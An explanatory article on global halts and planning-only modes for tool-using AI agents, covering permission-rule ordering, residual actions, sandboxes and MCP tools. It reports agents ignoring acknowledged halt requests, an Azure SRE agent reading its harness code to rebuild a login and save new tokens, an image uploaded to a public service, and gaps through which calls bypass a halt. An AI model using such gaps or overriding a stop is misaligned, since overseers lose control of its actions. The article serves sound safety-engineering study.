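# Emergency stops and planning-only modes for tool-using AI agents

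## What it means to halt an agent

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing an action, reading the result and continuing until its task ends. The model produces only text. The agent acts on the world, such as by sending an email or deleting a database row, through tool calls, which are structured requests that ordinary software receives and carries out. A person can therefore control an agent by blocking its tool calls, and two controls work this way. A global halt blocks every tool call from every agent it covers until a person lifts it. A planning-only mode lets an agent read information and write a plan, but blocks any action that would change anything else.

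Operators who press stop usually assume that nothing more will happen, and the names of the controls suggest the same. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested this assumption on the approval, cancellation and timeout controls of six widely used open-source agent frameworks and found that it did not fully hold for any of them.

### The agent loop

The harness is the software around the model. It sends the model each request, receives the tool calls in the reply, decides whether to run them and returns the results. In *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, Joshi (2026) catalogues the design decisions involved in building a harness, drawing mostly on the experience of building one. Joshi treats the model as untrusted and describes its reply as "a request, not a decision".

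A company might set an agent to tidy its customer database by merging duplicate records and deleting accounts that closed years ago. The harness sends the model this task and a list of the tools it may use. The model replies with a tool call, such as a query for all customers who share an email address. The harness checks that its rules permit the query, runs it with a database password the company has supplied, and sends the matching rows back to the model. The model reads the rows and replies with a second call, to merge two of the records, which the harness also checks and runs. The cycle repeats, perhaps several hundred times, until the model replies without a tool call, the run reaches a limit on steps or spending, or someone stops it.

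The model proposes actions but never touches the database. Software can block each action before it is executed, and a halt works by blocking actions at that point.

A model can propose several tool calls in one reply, and the harness may run them in parallel. Some calls take minutes. A call may also start a second agent or queue a job that runs overnight on another machine. When the person presses stop, some calls may therefore still be waiting for the harness to check them, others may already have been dispatched (in-flight calls), and calls that finished an hour ago may have started other processes. A residual action is any effect on the world that occurs after the halt.

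### Where a stop can act

The mildest way to stop an agent is to send it a request. A person types "stop" into the conversation, or a system the agent is using attaches a notice to its next reply. Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, proposes a standard form for such notices, which a server or database could send over its existing channels, and presents it as a cooperative control that has no force against an agent that ignores it. A request works only if the model picks the instruction out of everything else it is reading and then acts on it. In Munirathinam's trials, some models acknowledged a halt and finished the job anyway. Everything keeps running until the model complies. The advantage of a request is that a compliant agent can stop in a safe state. The proposed standard lets the agent complete whatever minimal step this requires before it reports back,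 so it could finish the second half of a merge, whereas a control that only refuses calls could leave the merge half done.

The alternative is an enforced stop, which software or infrastructure outside the model carries out regardless of what the model writes next. The closest place to the model to enforce it is the harness. Munirathinam also built an interceptor that ends the loop as soon as a halt notice appears in a tool result. The stop is guaranteed because the model never gets another turn, but only for agents inside the loop that the interceptor wraps. Joshi's general requirement is that once the harness has accepted a stop, no tool starts and no new request goes to the model. A harness that checks for a stop only once per step can let a call slip through. Checking before every tool start and every new request closes that gap but requires more checks.

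Neither kind of check deals with a command that is already running. The harness can kill the command and lose its partial work, or let it finish. It can also report an abort while the command keeps running. When Joshi interrupted a 30-second command in one mode of the harness, the result "aborted before completion" appeared at once, but in all three trials the command ran to the end and took effect. Three trials by the builder of one harness are thin evidence about harnesses in general, but they show that a command can still take effect after a harness reports aborting it.

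An administrator can also act further out, by revoking the agent's credentials (the passwords and access tokens it acts with) or by setting the company's gateway, if it has one, to refuse calls (a gateway is a server that passes many agents' calls on to the tools). The next database merge then fails even if the harness is faulty or a forgotten second copy of the agent is running on someone's laptop. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) explains that revocation by itself establishes only that the issuer no longer accepts one named token. Other credentials derived from that token may remain valid, and a service may have cached the old permission or may finish work it accepted before the revocation without checking the token again. The loop also continues, with the model proposing calls and reading error messages.

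Finally, someone can kill the harness's process or cut its network connection. Munirathinam lists both, along with revocation, among the backstops for an uncooperative client. Killing the process ends the loop but leaves in place any remote tasks, timers and queue entries that the agent created elsewhere. It may not stop the agent's own commands either. In some harnesses, according to Joshi, a crash leaves a tool's process running, so a call recorded as interrupted completes later. Cutting the network does not stop commands on the local machine, which can go on deleting files without it.

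Combining several of these stops may not close the gaps. Zhu and Wang construct a case that is easy to adapt to the customer database. Before anyone intervenes, the agent places a bulk deletion in a durable queue, a job list that outlives the program that wrote to it. The person then cancels the task and receives a success message, the administrator revokes the token, and the process exits. The reports of cancellation, revocation and exit are all true, but the queue had already accepted the job, and a worker on another machine deletes the accounts. The case shows only that this is possible, not how often it happens, but that is enough to rule out treating the three reports as proof that the work has ended. The person wants quiescence, the state in which no call, queued job or sub-agent started under the halted authority can still act. Zhu and Wang's procedure for establishing quiescence can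 return "yes", "no" or "indeterminate", and a timeout never counts as a yes. If an outside service offers no way to query a job, block it or learn that it has ended, nobody can certify that the job can no longer act.

### Two settings of one gate

Joshi describes a permission layer inside the harness that allows or refuses each tool call based on written rules, the current mode, an automatic checker and, where necessary, the person's answer to a question. A global halt and a planning-only mode are both settings of this layer. In a global halt, the layer refuses every call, and a gateway can also impose the halt on many harnesses at once. In planning-only mode, the layer allows reads and edits to the plan but refuses other changes. The order in which the layer checks its rules is important because an exception in the wrong place could override the halt.

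A halt is for emergencies, while a planning-only mode is for work done before people trust the agent. Halfway through the tidying, an employee might notice that the agent is merging records of different people who share a surname and a postcode. The employee can press stop without knowing whether the fault lies in the instructions, the data or the model. If four agents are working on the same database, the employee may not know which one is responsible, which is the reason for a halt that covers all of them. In planning-only mode, the agent queries the records and lists the pairs it would merge, with its reasons, so a person reading the list can catch the surname error before any records are merged.

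A planning-only mode therefore has an advantage, because the restriction applies before any change is under way. But its gate must correctly separate calls that change something from calls that do not, and Joshi points to commands that look read-only but run another program. A global halt does not depend on this distinction. It also stops reads, which matters if the agent is looking at records it should not see.

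### The industrial emergency stop

The emergency stop comes from machinery. An ordinary shutdown brings a machine's systems down in order, without damage. An emergency stop aborts the operation as fast as possible, even if that damages the equipment, and designers make it simple enough for a panicked operator or an untrained bystander to use. It does not depend on the machine's normal controls, and engineers commonly wire the button as a normally closed switch, so that a broken wire stops the machine instead of disabling the button. Under ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the international standard for emergency stops, a single human action must trigger the stop, and the person must not have to consider the effects first. The function must be available at all times and override every other operation without impairing protective functions such as the release of trapped people. The stop must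 hold until a person resets it by hand, and the reset must not itself start the machine.

Much of this carries over to agents, at least as a specification. A global halt differs from a stop button that ends one run because it holds until someone resets it manually. Under the ISO standard, an emergency stop covers the whole machine by default, with exceptions where stopping all linked machinery would create new hazards or disrupt production unnecessarily. A company with many agents faces the same choice about how much to stop. Zhu and Wang describe the software equivalent of the exception, in which a worker program may be serving two clients, and shutting it down to stop one client's job also destroys the other's valid work.

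The last requirement is harder to meet. Cutting the power to a saw removes most of the danger, because the danger is in the moving blade. An agent may already have queued harmful actions that will still run after it is halted, and the halt itself may break something, e.g. by interrupting a transfer of records between two systems. An operator who knows this will hesitate. ISO addresses a similar problem in machinery by distinguishing a stop that removes power at once from one that brings the machine to a controlled standstill and then removes power. ISO also classes the emergency stop as a complement to guards and other safeguards, not a replacement for them. For agents, the guards are restricted permissions and planning-only modes.

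### When a halt takes effect

Whether a halt "takes effect" is really five questions, and a system can do well on one and badly on the next.

1. Does the signal arrive? Some models skim past a halt notice inside the output of a command, because they are reading that output for data. An enforced halt has a delivery problem too, since the harness must read the halt setting from somewhere and that place may be unreachable. A control that fails closed refuses calls whenever it cannot read the setting.

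2. Does the model obey the halt, or does something outside the model enforce it? A stop rate means different things in the two cases. For a request, it describes how one model behaved on one task, and the next version of the model may behave differently. For an enforced stop, it describes whether the software works and whether every route to the world passes through it, a condition that Khan calls complete mediation.

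3. How many residual actions follow? Khan counts an effect as executed at its commit point, past which the tool cannot take the action back by itself, as when a mail server has accepted an email. The starting point of the count is less settled. Joshi starts from the moment the harness accepts the stop, and Khan from the moment the caller sees that the run has stopped, whereas the person at the keyboard would presumably start from the press of the button. Effects can land in between, so the same run may show no residual actions on one clock and several on another.

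4. Does the halt survive a restart? Supervising programs restart failed software as a matter of routine. Joshi warns that a marker meant for crash recovery can outlast a deliberate stop, so that the restarted harness resumes the work a person had stopped, though Joshi lists this as something believed and not as something tested. Resuming on purpose carries a risk of its own: where a framework reruns a step from its beginning, an email that went out before the pause can go out twice.

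5. Is the system in a usable state afterwards? The tidying agent may leave two records half merged. Joshi describes a run that, if killed at the wrong instant, leaves behind both its running command and the lock that it had taken. Quiescence does not settle this question, because Zhu and Wang explicitly separate it from rollback: effects committed before the halt stay committed, and someone has to repair them.

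Few studies answer more than one or two of these questions. For instance, Munirathinam's trials of halts during a task test whether a model notices and obeys. The task is a read-only health check of a server, so a halt could hardly leave anything half done. Khan's framework probes test whether actions take effect during a pause or after a stop, but they run without a model, so they don't measure obedience.

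## How a halt that denies every tool call works

Administrators can set up a global halt with the permission systems that vendors already ship with their agents. These systems let them write rules that block particular tools, and a global halt is a rule that blocks all of them. How well it works depends on when the gate checks the rule and on what the agents started before the rule took effect.

### One call through the gate

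Azure SRE Agent is Microsoft's agent for keeping cloud systems running (SRE stands for site reliability engineering). It can read logs, restart servers and change settings. Suppose an engineer is using it to investigate a slow website. Tired of approving server restarts, the engineer has added a rule that lets them run without approval in this conversation only. The model now proposes another restart.

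According to Microsoft's *Tool access policies*, the call first passes through any hooks (scripts or model-based checks that the customer's administrators set up to inspect calls). If no hook decides the matter, the software checks the access rules for a matching deny rule, then an allow rule, then a rule that requires a person's approval. The engineer's allow rule covers restarts and no deny rule does, so the restart runs at once.

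To halt everything, an administrator adds the pattern `*`, which matches every tool, to the global deny list. When the model proposes its next restart, the software checks the deny rule before the engineer's exception and blocks the call. Only the global scope, which administrators control, may contain deny rules. The engineer cannot get around the block by writing a new exception, because rules for one custom agent or one conversation can add permissions but cannot weaken a global deny.

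This order matters because a halt is the broadest possible rule. If specific rules overrode general ones, every exception would still apply during a halt, and people tend to write exceptions for the actions their agents perform most often. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) uses the term "deny-overrides" for the safer arrangement, in which one applicable deny rule blocks a call no matter how many rules would allow it. When a deny rule matches every call, the allow rules have no effect, so nobody has to find and delete them in an emergency, and they are still there when someone lifts the halt.

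Other vendors order their checks in similar ways, but the differences matter in an emergency. Docker's tool for running agents checks deny rules, then allow rules, then ask rules, according to its *Permissions* documentation. It combines the user's rules with those in the agent's configuration file, and a deny from either source takes precedence. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, checks deny rules, then ask rules, then allow rules, and Anthropic states that a rule's specificity does not change this order. The gateway described in SecureAuth's *Access Policies* instead reads a single list from top to bottom and applies the first rule that matches, so a halt placed below "allow database queries" would not stop those queries. The gateway also skips draft and disabled rules, so an administrator who prepares a halt in advance must remember to activate it.

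GitLab's *Agent tool governance*, a beta feature of the software development platform, lets administrators set each tool to Always Allow, Always Ask or Always Deny. A project's rule can be stricter than its group's rule, but not looser. Denied tools are left out of the list the model receives. Halting every tool call means setting every tool to Always Deny, but this might miss tools added later, because GitLab's documentation page says that a tool with no rule at any level defaults to Always Allow. The same page says that tools that write or delete default to Always Ask, which is hard to reconcile with the first default.

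In Azure, if an administrator's hook returns "allow", the call runs despite a global deny, although Microsoft logs every such override. A forgotten hook that approves routine restarts would therefore keep approving them during a halt. In Claude Code, a hook's approval does not override the deny rules, which Anthropic says apply even in the mode that bypasses permission prompts.

Some calls may already be waiting for a person's approval when the halt begins. If the harness checked the deny rules before asking for approval and does not check them again, a call approved after the halt begins will still run. Joshi lists this among the cases that break a stop. The harness can prevent it by withdrawing every open request when the halt begins and refusing any answers that arrive later.

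Vendor documentation is good evidence of what the vendors intend. An administrator can learn from it that a `*` rule should override an engineer's exception, and can write a test to confirm this. But it is poor evidence of how the software behaves when many agents call tools at once, when the rule store responds slowly or when a process crashes halfway through an update. Even someone who knows the right order of checks can fail to implement it. Joshi's catalogue requires a harness to decide whether to refuse a call before it consults modes, hooks or people, but Joshi reports that the harness behind the catalogue does not do this.

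### How soon the halt reaches every agent

The program that blocks tool calls is often separate from the one that determines which calls to block. For companies with many agents, Microsoft describes a setup where an enforcement point in front of every tool queries a shared decision point. A single change at the decision point then applies to all the agents. But each query takes time and fails when the network fails, so engineers may prefer to keep a recent copy of the answer, called a cached flag, close to each agent.

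In Claude Code, how soon a deny rule takes effect depends on who sets it and how. When the person at the keyboard adds one, it applies from the next tool call. Before version 2.1.234, Claude Code held the command that opens the rules dialog until the agent's turn had finished. A rule that an organisation sets centrally takes longer. According to Anthropic's *Server-managed settings*, each copy of Claude Code receives updated settings when it next starts or at its next hourly poll of the server.

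To illustrate the effect of a delay, suppose a company runs N = 40 agents. Each agent starts a call every 5 seconds (r = 0.2 calls per second), and each call lasts d = 3 seconds. Each harness uses its copy of the halt flag for t = 10 seconds before reading the flag again.

Each agent spends 3 of every 5 seconds inside a call, so on average 24 calls are in flight when the person presses stop. The 40 agents together start 8 calls per second. In the worst case every harness has read the flag just before the press and carries on for the full 10 seconds, which adds 80 calls. The total number of calls that finish after the press is then

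N × r × (d + t) = 40 × 0.2 × (3 + 10) = 104.

If the harnesses refresh their copies at unrelated moments, the average copy has 5 seconds left before its next refresh, and about 40 extra calls start instead of 80. The table assumes the worst case and varies only how often the harness reads the flag. The hourly row uses Claude Code's polling interval but not its workload.

| How often the harness reads the flag | In flight at the press | May still start | Total |
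|---|---|---|---|
| Before every call | 24 | 0 | 24 |
| Every 10 seconds | 24 | 80 | 104 |
| Every hour | 24 | 28,800 | 28,824 |

Checking before every call removes the 80 but leaves the 24, because those calls passed the check before anyone pressed stop. A call can also get through if someone presses stop in the brief gap between reading the flag and sending the call. Such races are hard to test for. Joshi recommends repeating the riskiest phases of a stop thirty times. One of Joshi's own stop tests failed once in ten grouped runs, and Joshi could not find the cause.

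The number of calls in flight depends on how long calls actually run, which may differ from the configured timeout. In one run of Joshi's harness, a command with a 3-second timeout kept running after the harness reported the timeout, and kept the turn from ending for 45 seconds. A few slow calls can also account for most of the average duration. If one call in a hundred took ten minutes and the agents kept starting calls at the same rate, the mean duration would rise to about 9 seconds and the number in flight to about 72.

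The formula counts calls without regard to what they do. Most of the 104 might be harmless reads, but one might submit a job that deletes a million records, and the formula would still count it as a single call lasting a fraction of a second.

### When the harness cannot read the flag

A harness that loses contact with the flag must either refuse calls (fail closed) or let them through (fail open). GitLab fails closed, so the agent receives no tools if the governance service has a persistent error. SecureAuth fails closed for individual rules. When a rule's condition is broken, the gateway ignores the rule if it would allow a call and enforces it if it would deny one. Claude Code lets the organisation choose. *Claude managed-settings.json · Codex requirements.toml*, a guide by the security company PromptArmor, describes an option that makes Claude Code exit at startup if it cannot fetch fresh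 central settings. Without the option, Claude Code starts without waiting for them.

If agents fail closed, meaning they refuse tool calls when they can't reach the flag service, an outage of that service stops every agent, including any that are helping to repair it. Failing open, which allows the calls instead, is worse for a halt because the fault that made someone press stop may also have cut the connection that would have delivered the stop. A compromise is to keep applying the last known permission for a short fixed period, t in the formula, and then refuse calls.

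A restart can also remove a halt that exists only in the harness's memory, because the halt is lost when the process ends and the supervising software then starts a new copy without it. Docker stores each session's safety mode, so a resumed session keeps the mode it had. But according to Docker's documentation, a session that a program creates without naming a mode picks up the agent author's default only when it first runs. If the server restarts before then, the session falls back to an older default, in which read-only tools run automatically and everything else requires approval. An author who had chosen "restricted", a mode that refuses anything not known to be safe unless a rule allows it, would get looser restrictions after the restart. A halt is safer in durable storage outside the harness, provided that the harness reads it before its first tool call.

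### What "global" covers, and who may lift it

The scope of a "global" halt differs by product. In Azure SRE Agent, it covers all the custom agents and conversations under one SRE Agent, so a company with three SRE Agents must halt each one separately. In Docker, it covers the agents that one user runs, because the rules are in that user's configuration file. In GitLab, the widest rule covers a top-level group and its projects. A company that uses all three products would need at least three halts, or one gateway that every call passes through.

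Once someone knows where the fault lies, a narrower halt preserves more work. An administrator can deny a single tool, such as a faulty delete command, or halt a single confused agent, though not every rule system supports the second option. Azure, for example, allows deny rules only at the global level. This restriction protects the global halt, but it also prevents an administrator from using deny rules to stop one custom agent while the others keep running.

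The people who can stop an agent need not be the same people who can lift the halt. Microsoft's *User Roles and Permissions* gives both rights only to administrators, who control the agent's settings, so an engineer who notices a fault at night may have to wake someone. GitLab separates the two rights by allowing a project only to be stricter than its group. A project's maintainer can deny a tool that the group allows, but cannot allow one that the group denies. Letting many people stop a system makes sense when stopping it does little harm. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study of stopping as a legal problem, uses the escalator as the simplest case. Anyone may press the red button because doing so is generally safe, although a needless press can still injure riders. A needless halt of 40 agents may interrupt 24 tool calls.

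The agent must not be able to lift the halt. Microsoft describes an early test of Azure SRE Agent in which the agent shared a filesystem with its harness. When its GitHub access token expired during a task, the agent read the harness's source code, rebuilt the login procedure, asked a researcher to complete the login, and saved the new tokens for reuse. No attacker was involved, and the agent was only trying to finish its work. A halt flag in a file that such an agent can edit would offer little protection. Microsoft has since moved the harness out of the agent's reach. Docker enforces its permissions on the user's machine and warns against relying on them as a security boundary for untrusted agents.

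### Calls that never reach the gate

A halt depends on complete mediation, a principle that the computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder set out in 1975. According to *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), a proposal for holding agents to formal commitments, mediation is complete only if the agent cannot act without going through it.

Agents can often still act after a halt that denies every tool call. The gate checks a shell command once, before it starts, but the command may launch a script that reads files and contacts servers for the next hour. Those later actions are not tool calls, so the halt does not stop them. The University of Vermont, in its guidance on Claude Code, distinguishes the agent's built-in file tools from the programs that a shell command starts. Both can reach the same files, and a control on one does not automatically cover the other. Microsoft found a similar gap in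 Azure SRE Agent, but only after the agent was in use. An action that the team had blocked through one tool was still available through a second channel that bypassed the hooks. The team has since closed the gap.

Listing every route an agent can take may show that fewer are checked than the designer thought. *Governed MCP* (2026) describes an experimental operating system with a gate for agents' tool calls. The author first claimed that all 123 paths from agent to system passed through a check, but withdrew the claim after building a test that listed every path an agent could reach and found that 43 of the 59 were checked. The author still reports complete coverage of the main routes, including tool calls, but six known gaps remain on another route.

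A gate placed lower in the system catches more. *AgentBouncer* (2026) intercepts system calls, the requests through which any program asks the operating system to open a file or a network connection, and blocks the unsafe ones before they take effect. A halt at this level could in principle block calls from a script that is already running. However, *AgentBouncer* stores each decision and reuses it for the rest of the run, so the halt would have to override stored decisions. Otherwise, a script might continue to repeat an action that was allowed before the halt.

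An agent whose calls are refused also keeps running. The model receives an error for each call and may try other routes to its goal, some of which the gate might not cover. Joshi recommends stating in each refusal where it came from and that the action did not happen, but leaves open whether models then retry the same action in different words. A harness can remove the risk by ending the loop as well as refusing the calls.

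### What refusal cannot undo

Denying tool calls prevents new actions, but it cannot recall a payment that the bank has already sent, or finish or reverse a database migration that has moved half the records to a new format. It also cannot stop a job that another system has already accepted, such as the queued deletion in Zhu and Wang's example.

A strict halt even stops agents from making repairs, because restoring the migrated records takes further database calls, which the halt also blocks. An exception for repairs would be an allow rule that overrides the global deny, which deny-first ordering is meant to prevent. Azure's hook override could allow repairs, but it would leave a permanent way around the halt. People could instead make repairs with their own credentials, outside the agents' gate. This keeps the halt intact but requires someone who knows how to make them.

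A halt can either drain or cancel the calls already in flight. Draining means starting no new calls and letting current ones finish, which avoids half-done work but also lets any harmful call finish. Cancelling means ending current calls at once, which limits further harm if the cancellation works. In Khan's tests, some effects occurred after the framework had reported a cancellation. Cancelling can also leave work half-done, and nobody may know how far a call got. After a crash, Joshi's harness gives the model a placeholder result that reads "outcome unknown, check before repeating", which would be a useful label for cancelled calls too.

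Rolling back, or restoring an earlier state, is possible only for some effects. *Kairos* (2026), a security layer that monitors everything an agent sends and receives, distinguishes changes to state from effects on other parties. It can hold a file change in a staging area, where it is easy to discard, until it is safe to release. An email or payment takes effect at the recipient's end, so *Kairos* can only delay or block it. If a halt arrives during the delay, nothing has been sent and nothing needs to be recalled, but the delay also means that an agent that needs the recipient's answer must wait. Even after files are restored, the agent's context still records the change as made, so *Kairos* must notify the agent when it refuses an action it was holding.

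The usual aim of a halt is a safe state, in which the system can stay stopped without causing further harm. The EU's AI Act requires that high-risk systems be able to halt in such a state, but Perez observes that it does not specify what counts as safe. That depends on the job. A migration is in a safe state before it begins, after it ends, and perhaps at checkpoints in between. A batch of payments may be safe to interrupt between any two payments, as long as a reliable record shows which ones went out. For a server restart, the safe state is usually a running server, so cancelling halfway is the worst option.

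These differences are a reason to stop agents in stages. The mildest step refuses changes but permits reads, so the agent can still report what it was doing. The next refuses every new call and gives running calls a fixed time to finish. After that, the harness cancels any remaining calls, and finally an administrator revokes credentials and kills processes. In the illustrative fleet, ten seconds would be enough for all 24 three-second calls to finish, but a twenty-minute migration would still be running. Even the mildest step carries a risk, because the agent may send data elsewhere in order to read it. When Azure SRE Agent needed to read the text in a screenshot during a test, it uploaded the image to a free public service.

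One button can start a graduated stop and still meet ISO's single-action rule for machinery, which is meant to spare a frightened person from having to choose. The gate refuses new calls immediately, and timers trigger the later steps. But the timers run the same way whether a pending call is a half-finished repair or the deletion that made someone press the button. Whoever connects a tool to the agents can settle this beforehand by recording, for each kind of call, whether a halt should let it finish or kill it.

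## How planning-only modes work, and tests of whether they hold

A planning-only mode also depends on sorting tool calls in advance. To block the calls that change something, developers can instruct the model not to make them, have the harness reject them, or omit the tools that make them from the list the model receives. Claude Code uses more than one of these methods, and which ones apply depends on how the person started the session.

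### Three ways to block a write

Suppose an employee switches a coding agent to planning mode and asks how it would merge duplicate customer records. Partway through its research, the model decides to save a script as `merge.sql`.

When planning mode is only an instruction, the harness adds a sentence or two to the prompt, such as "do not change any files until the user approves a plan", but the model keeps its file-writing tool. A model that follows the instruction puts any script it writes in the plan instead of saving it. If the model calls the tool anyway, the harness handles the call as it would in any other mode, so the file may be saved without anyone's approval.

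An instruction can express distinctions that are hard to program, such as permission to run the tests but not to fix any failures. But it is still a request to stop, and it can lose its effect as a session gets longer. Bui (2026) calls this "instruction fade-out" in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal*. Bui's open-source coding agent, OpenDev, counters this by repeating relevant instructions when the model is about to act.

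With a runtime check, the model again sees the writing tool and proposes the call. Before running it, the harness checks the session's mode, finds that planning is on, and returns an error. The model reads the error and continues planning. This enforced stop holds if the harness has recorded the right mode and recognises the call as a write.

The harness can also act one step earlier, by sending the model definitions of the tools that read and search but not of those that write files. The model will then usually put the script in its plan, and it wastes no steps on calls that the harness would refuse. Bui chose this design for OpenDev's planner and argues that it eliminates write attempts during planning. That claim is slightly too strong, because a model can still call a tool it wasn't given, perhaps one it knows from other software. The harness must then refuse the call. All of OpenDev's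 agents share one tool registry, the component that carries out their calls, so a write call from the planner could still succeed unless the registry checks which tools the planner may use.

Claude Code's permission rules offer both kinds of enforcement. Soldani (2026), in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, explains that a deny rule for a whole tool removes the tool from the model's view, while a deny rule for particular commands leaves the tool visible and blocks the matching calls. (Soldani checked the handbook mainly against Anthropic's documentation, so it has the same limits as evidence.)

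Even a strict planning mode needs somewhere to save the plan. OpenDev's planner saves it to a file in a scratch directory. Similarly, *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI* (Kipruto, Wotherspoon and Lyalin, 2026) describes a read-only mode in which Google's coding agent for the terminal can modify only its own planning files. The harness has to restrict where the tool for saving plans can write, or the model could use it to save `merge.sql`.

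### The shell

Leaving tools off the list works well when each tool does one thing, but the shell, which runs typed commands, can do almost anything. The command `cat customers.csv` prints a file, while `cat customers.csv > backup.csv` creates one. `sed` prints an edited copy of a text or, with the option `-i`, overwrites the original. `npm test` runs whatever is in the project's test script, which might reset a database. The harness receives all of these as calls to the same tool with different text.

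The simplest answer is to remove the shell, as the coding assistant Continue did in its plan mode as of December 2025, according to Continue's *What is Plan mode?*. Without a shell, the agent cannot run the tests or check which version of a library is on the machine, so parts of its plan may be guesses. Specialised tools can replace some of the shell's functions. Google's published list of the only tools that Gemini CLI allows during planning includes separate tools for reading files, listing directories and searching text. A list of permitted tools also excludes anything its author didn't think of.

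Claude Code keeps the shell and decides about each command. Anthropic describes three cases, and the first one that matches the session applies.

| Session | File edits before approval | Shell commands during planning |
|---|---|---|
| Interactive terminal session with bypass mode available | Possible | Run without a prompt or classifier review, with a few exceptions |
| Auto mode available and left on for planning (the default) | Blocked | A classifier approves or blocks almost all of them |
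| Auto mode unavailable or turned off for planning | Blocked | A built-in set of read-only commands runs, and the person decides on the rest |

The classifier is a second model that reviews actions in place of the person. Anthropic says that in auto mode it blocks actions that go beyond the request, target unrecognised infrastructure, or appear to follow hostile text the agent has read. These criteria concern whether an action is dangerous, not whether it changes anything, so a command that saves `merge.sql` in the project folder might meet none of them, unless the classifier treats any change as going beyond a request to plan. Anthropic warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety".

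Without the classifier, Claude Code asks the person to approve every command outside the read-only set, even if they have set the sandbox (a restricted environment for running commands) to approve commands automatically. This is stricter, but a long investigation may produce many approval prompts.

The case in the top row is easy to overlook. Bypass mode skips nearly all permission checks, and one startup option makes it available without turning it on. If someone starts a session with that option and later chooses plan mode, Claude Code does not block edits before approval, even if they never used bypass mode. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, it even automatically approves writes to protected paths, which it otherwise does only in bypass mode. Deny rules still apply, but for most other actions plan mode in such a session is just an instruction to the model. Anthropic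 documents this behaviour, so it is intentional, but a person who sees "plan mode on" in the status bar could easily assume that the software is blocking edits.

An operating system can enforce the restriction without interpreting the command. Under a read-only sandbox, `sed -i` starts normally, but the operating system blocks its attempt to open the file for writing. It would also block the same attempt by a script that the command had launched. OpenAI advises users of Codex, its coding agent, to switch to a read-only mode when they want to plan without making changes. It says the sandbox lets them rely on enforced limits as well as on the agent's intentions.

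Test programs often write caches and logs, and some fail in a read-only sandbox because they can't. The sandbox also protects only the machine it runs on, so a command with network access could still delete a record on a remote server. Codex's default sandbox prevents this for shell commands by keeping the network off unless the user turns it on.

### Tools that other people run

Many agents also use tools from outside the harness, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to external services. An MCP server gives the harness each tool's name and description, and can add labels such as "read-only" or "destructive". The harness does not have access to the tool's code.

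Coding agents treat MCP tools very differently during planning. Continue removes its own write tools but leaves every MCP tool available. Its documentation says the agent cannot make any system changes in plan mode, but this is true only if none of the connected tools can make changes. If a company has connected a database server with a tool for deleting accounts, the agent could delete accounts while planning. Google allows only read-only MCP tools, such as one that reads a GitHub issue or the structure of a database. OpenAI says that Codex always needs approval to use a tool labelled destructive, even if the tool is also labelled read-only.

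None of these rules catches a tool whose only label is wrong. A server's developer might in good faith label a `run_query` tool read-only because people mostly use it to look things up, even though it accepts any database command, including a deletion. Such a tool has the same problem as the shell, and the harness has even less information about it. Sandboxing the shell does not help either, because in Claude Code, as Soldani notes, MCP servers on the user's own machine run outside the sandbox with the user's full access.

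A read-only database account is a more reliable safeguard than the tool's label. If an administrator gives the MCP server such an account, the database will reject deletions, however the tool is labeled and whatever calls the model makes. The administrator can test this by trying to delete a dummy record. If a service doesn't offer read-only accounts, the administrator can only trust the label or leave the tool out.

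A browser is even harder to restrict, because a click may open a page or submit an order. Soldani warns that Claude Code's plan mode does not make the browser safe. The documentation lists permission prompts during planning for opening a new tab and recording the screen, but not for clicking or typing.

A planning agent could also get around its restrictions by asking another agent to do the work. Anthropic partly guards against this. If the classifier reviews commands during planning, it also reviews messages to other agents before Claude Code delivers them. Soldani adds that sub-agents in Claude Code's automated workflows stay in plan mode if the main session is in it.

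Anthropic's Agent SDK is a toolkit for building products on Claude Code. In its TypeScript version, a developer can mark a custom tool as always requiring approval. But Anthropic says that in plan mode, Claude Code can approve a call to that tool before the developer's own approval function runs. A developer who wants a person to see every such call should therefore test the tool in plan mode as well as in the ordinary mode.

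### A planner that got stuck

OpenDev's first planning mode had the opposite defect. The main agent had four tools for planning: one to enter the mode, one to leave it, one to create a plan and one to edit it. While the mode was on, the agent could only read. If the model failed to call the exit tool at the right moment, as sometimes happened, the session stayed read-only until a person intervened. Bui does not report how often this happened.

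Bui fixed the problem by removing the planning mode. When a task needs planning, the main agent now starts a sub-agent called the Planner, which has its own conversation and tools for reading and searching. The Planner explores the code, assesses the risks and writes a plan that includes the files to change, the steps, and how to verify the result. It returns the plan's location to the main agent, which then calls a tool to show the user the plan. The user can approve it or ask for a revision. The Planner's work ends automatically when it returns the location, so no model has to take a separate step to leave a mode.

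The redesign also narrowed the read-only restriction, which used to cover the whole conversation during planning and now covers only the Planner. The main agent keeps all its tools throughout, so only its ordinary approval rules, not the Planner's short tool list, can stop it from editing before the user has seen a plan.

OpenDev starts planning when the user types `/plan` or when it detects from the wording of a request that the user wants a plan. If it misses such a request, the main agent starts work without planning first, and with full access.

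The old failure was safer for a user who wants to be sure that nothing changes, because a stuck session is annoying but leaves the files alone. Bui's reasons for the new design are mainly practical: sessions no longer get stuck, the Planner can work alongside other sub-agents, and the model has one planning tool to understand instead of four. These are reasonable aims for a coding assistant, but meeting them doesn't guarantee a read-only session. A harness could do both if it ended the planning mode itself, for instance when the user approves the plan, instead of relying on the model to end it.

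### Tests on the Pi harness

Fewer sources test planning modes than describe them. Ji (2026) ran a small test in *Reconfigurable Action Theories*, as part of a larger project to describe agent harnesses in formal logic. An action theory is a set of rules stating which actions are possible in a given situation and what each one changes. Harnesses can gain and lose tools while they run, so Ji extended action theories to let an action change these rules.

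Pi is an open-source harness for coding agents whose developers supply an example extension that adds a planning mode. In Ji's test of eight attempted operations, the extension let the agent read and search a task file but rejected a write to that file and a shell command that would have created another file. After the session left planning mode, a write to the task file succeeded.

Ji's formal description of this uses a single true-or-false fact, `planMode`, and a rule that makes the write impossible while `planMode` is true. Leaving the mode makes it false. Before each operation, Ji used the description to compute whether Pi would carry it out and what the files would then contain. The predictions were right for all eight operations in this test and all 16 in two other tests on Pi. Across the three tests, Pi carried out 18 operations and refused six.

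In the planning test, the version of the extension that Ji used blocked one direct write and one shell command, and the block ended when the mode did. The test was useful because a successful write during planning would have shown that the mode was broken. But two blocked attempts are little evidence about other commands. A mode that let through three out of every four file-changing commands would still block two randomly chosen ones about one time in sixteen (¼ × ¼). Ji's two were also not random, and both were straightforward attempts to change a file.

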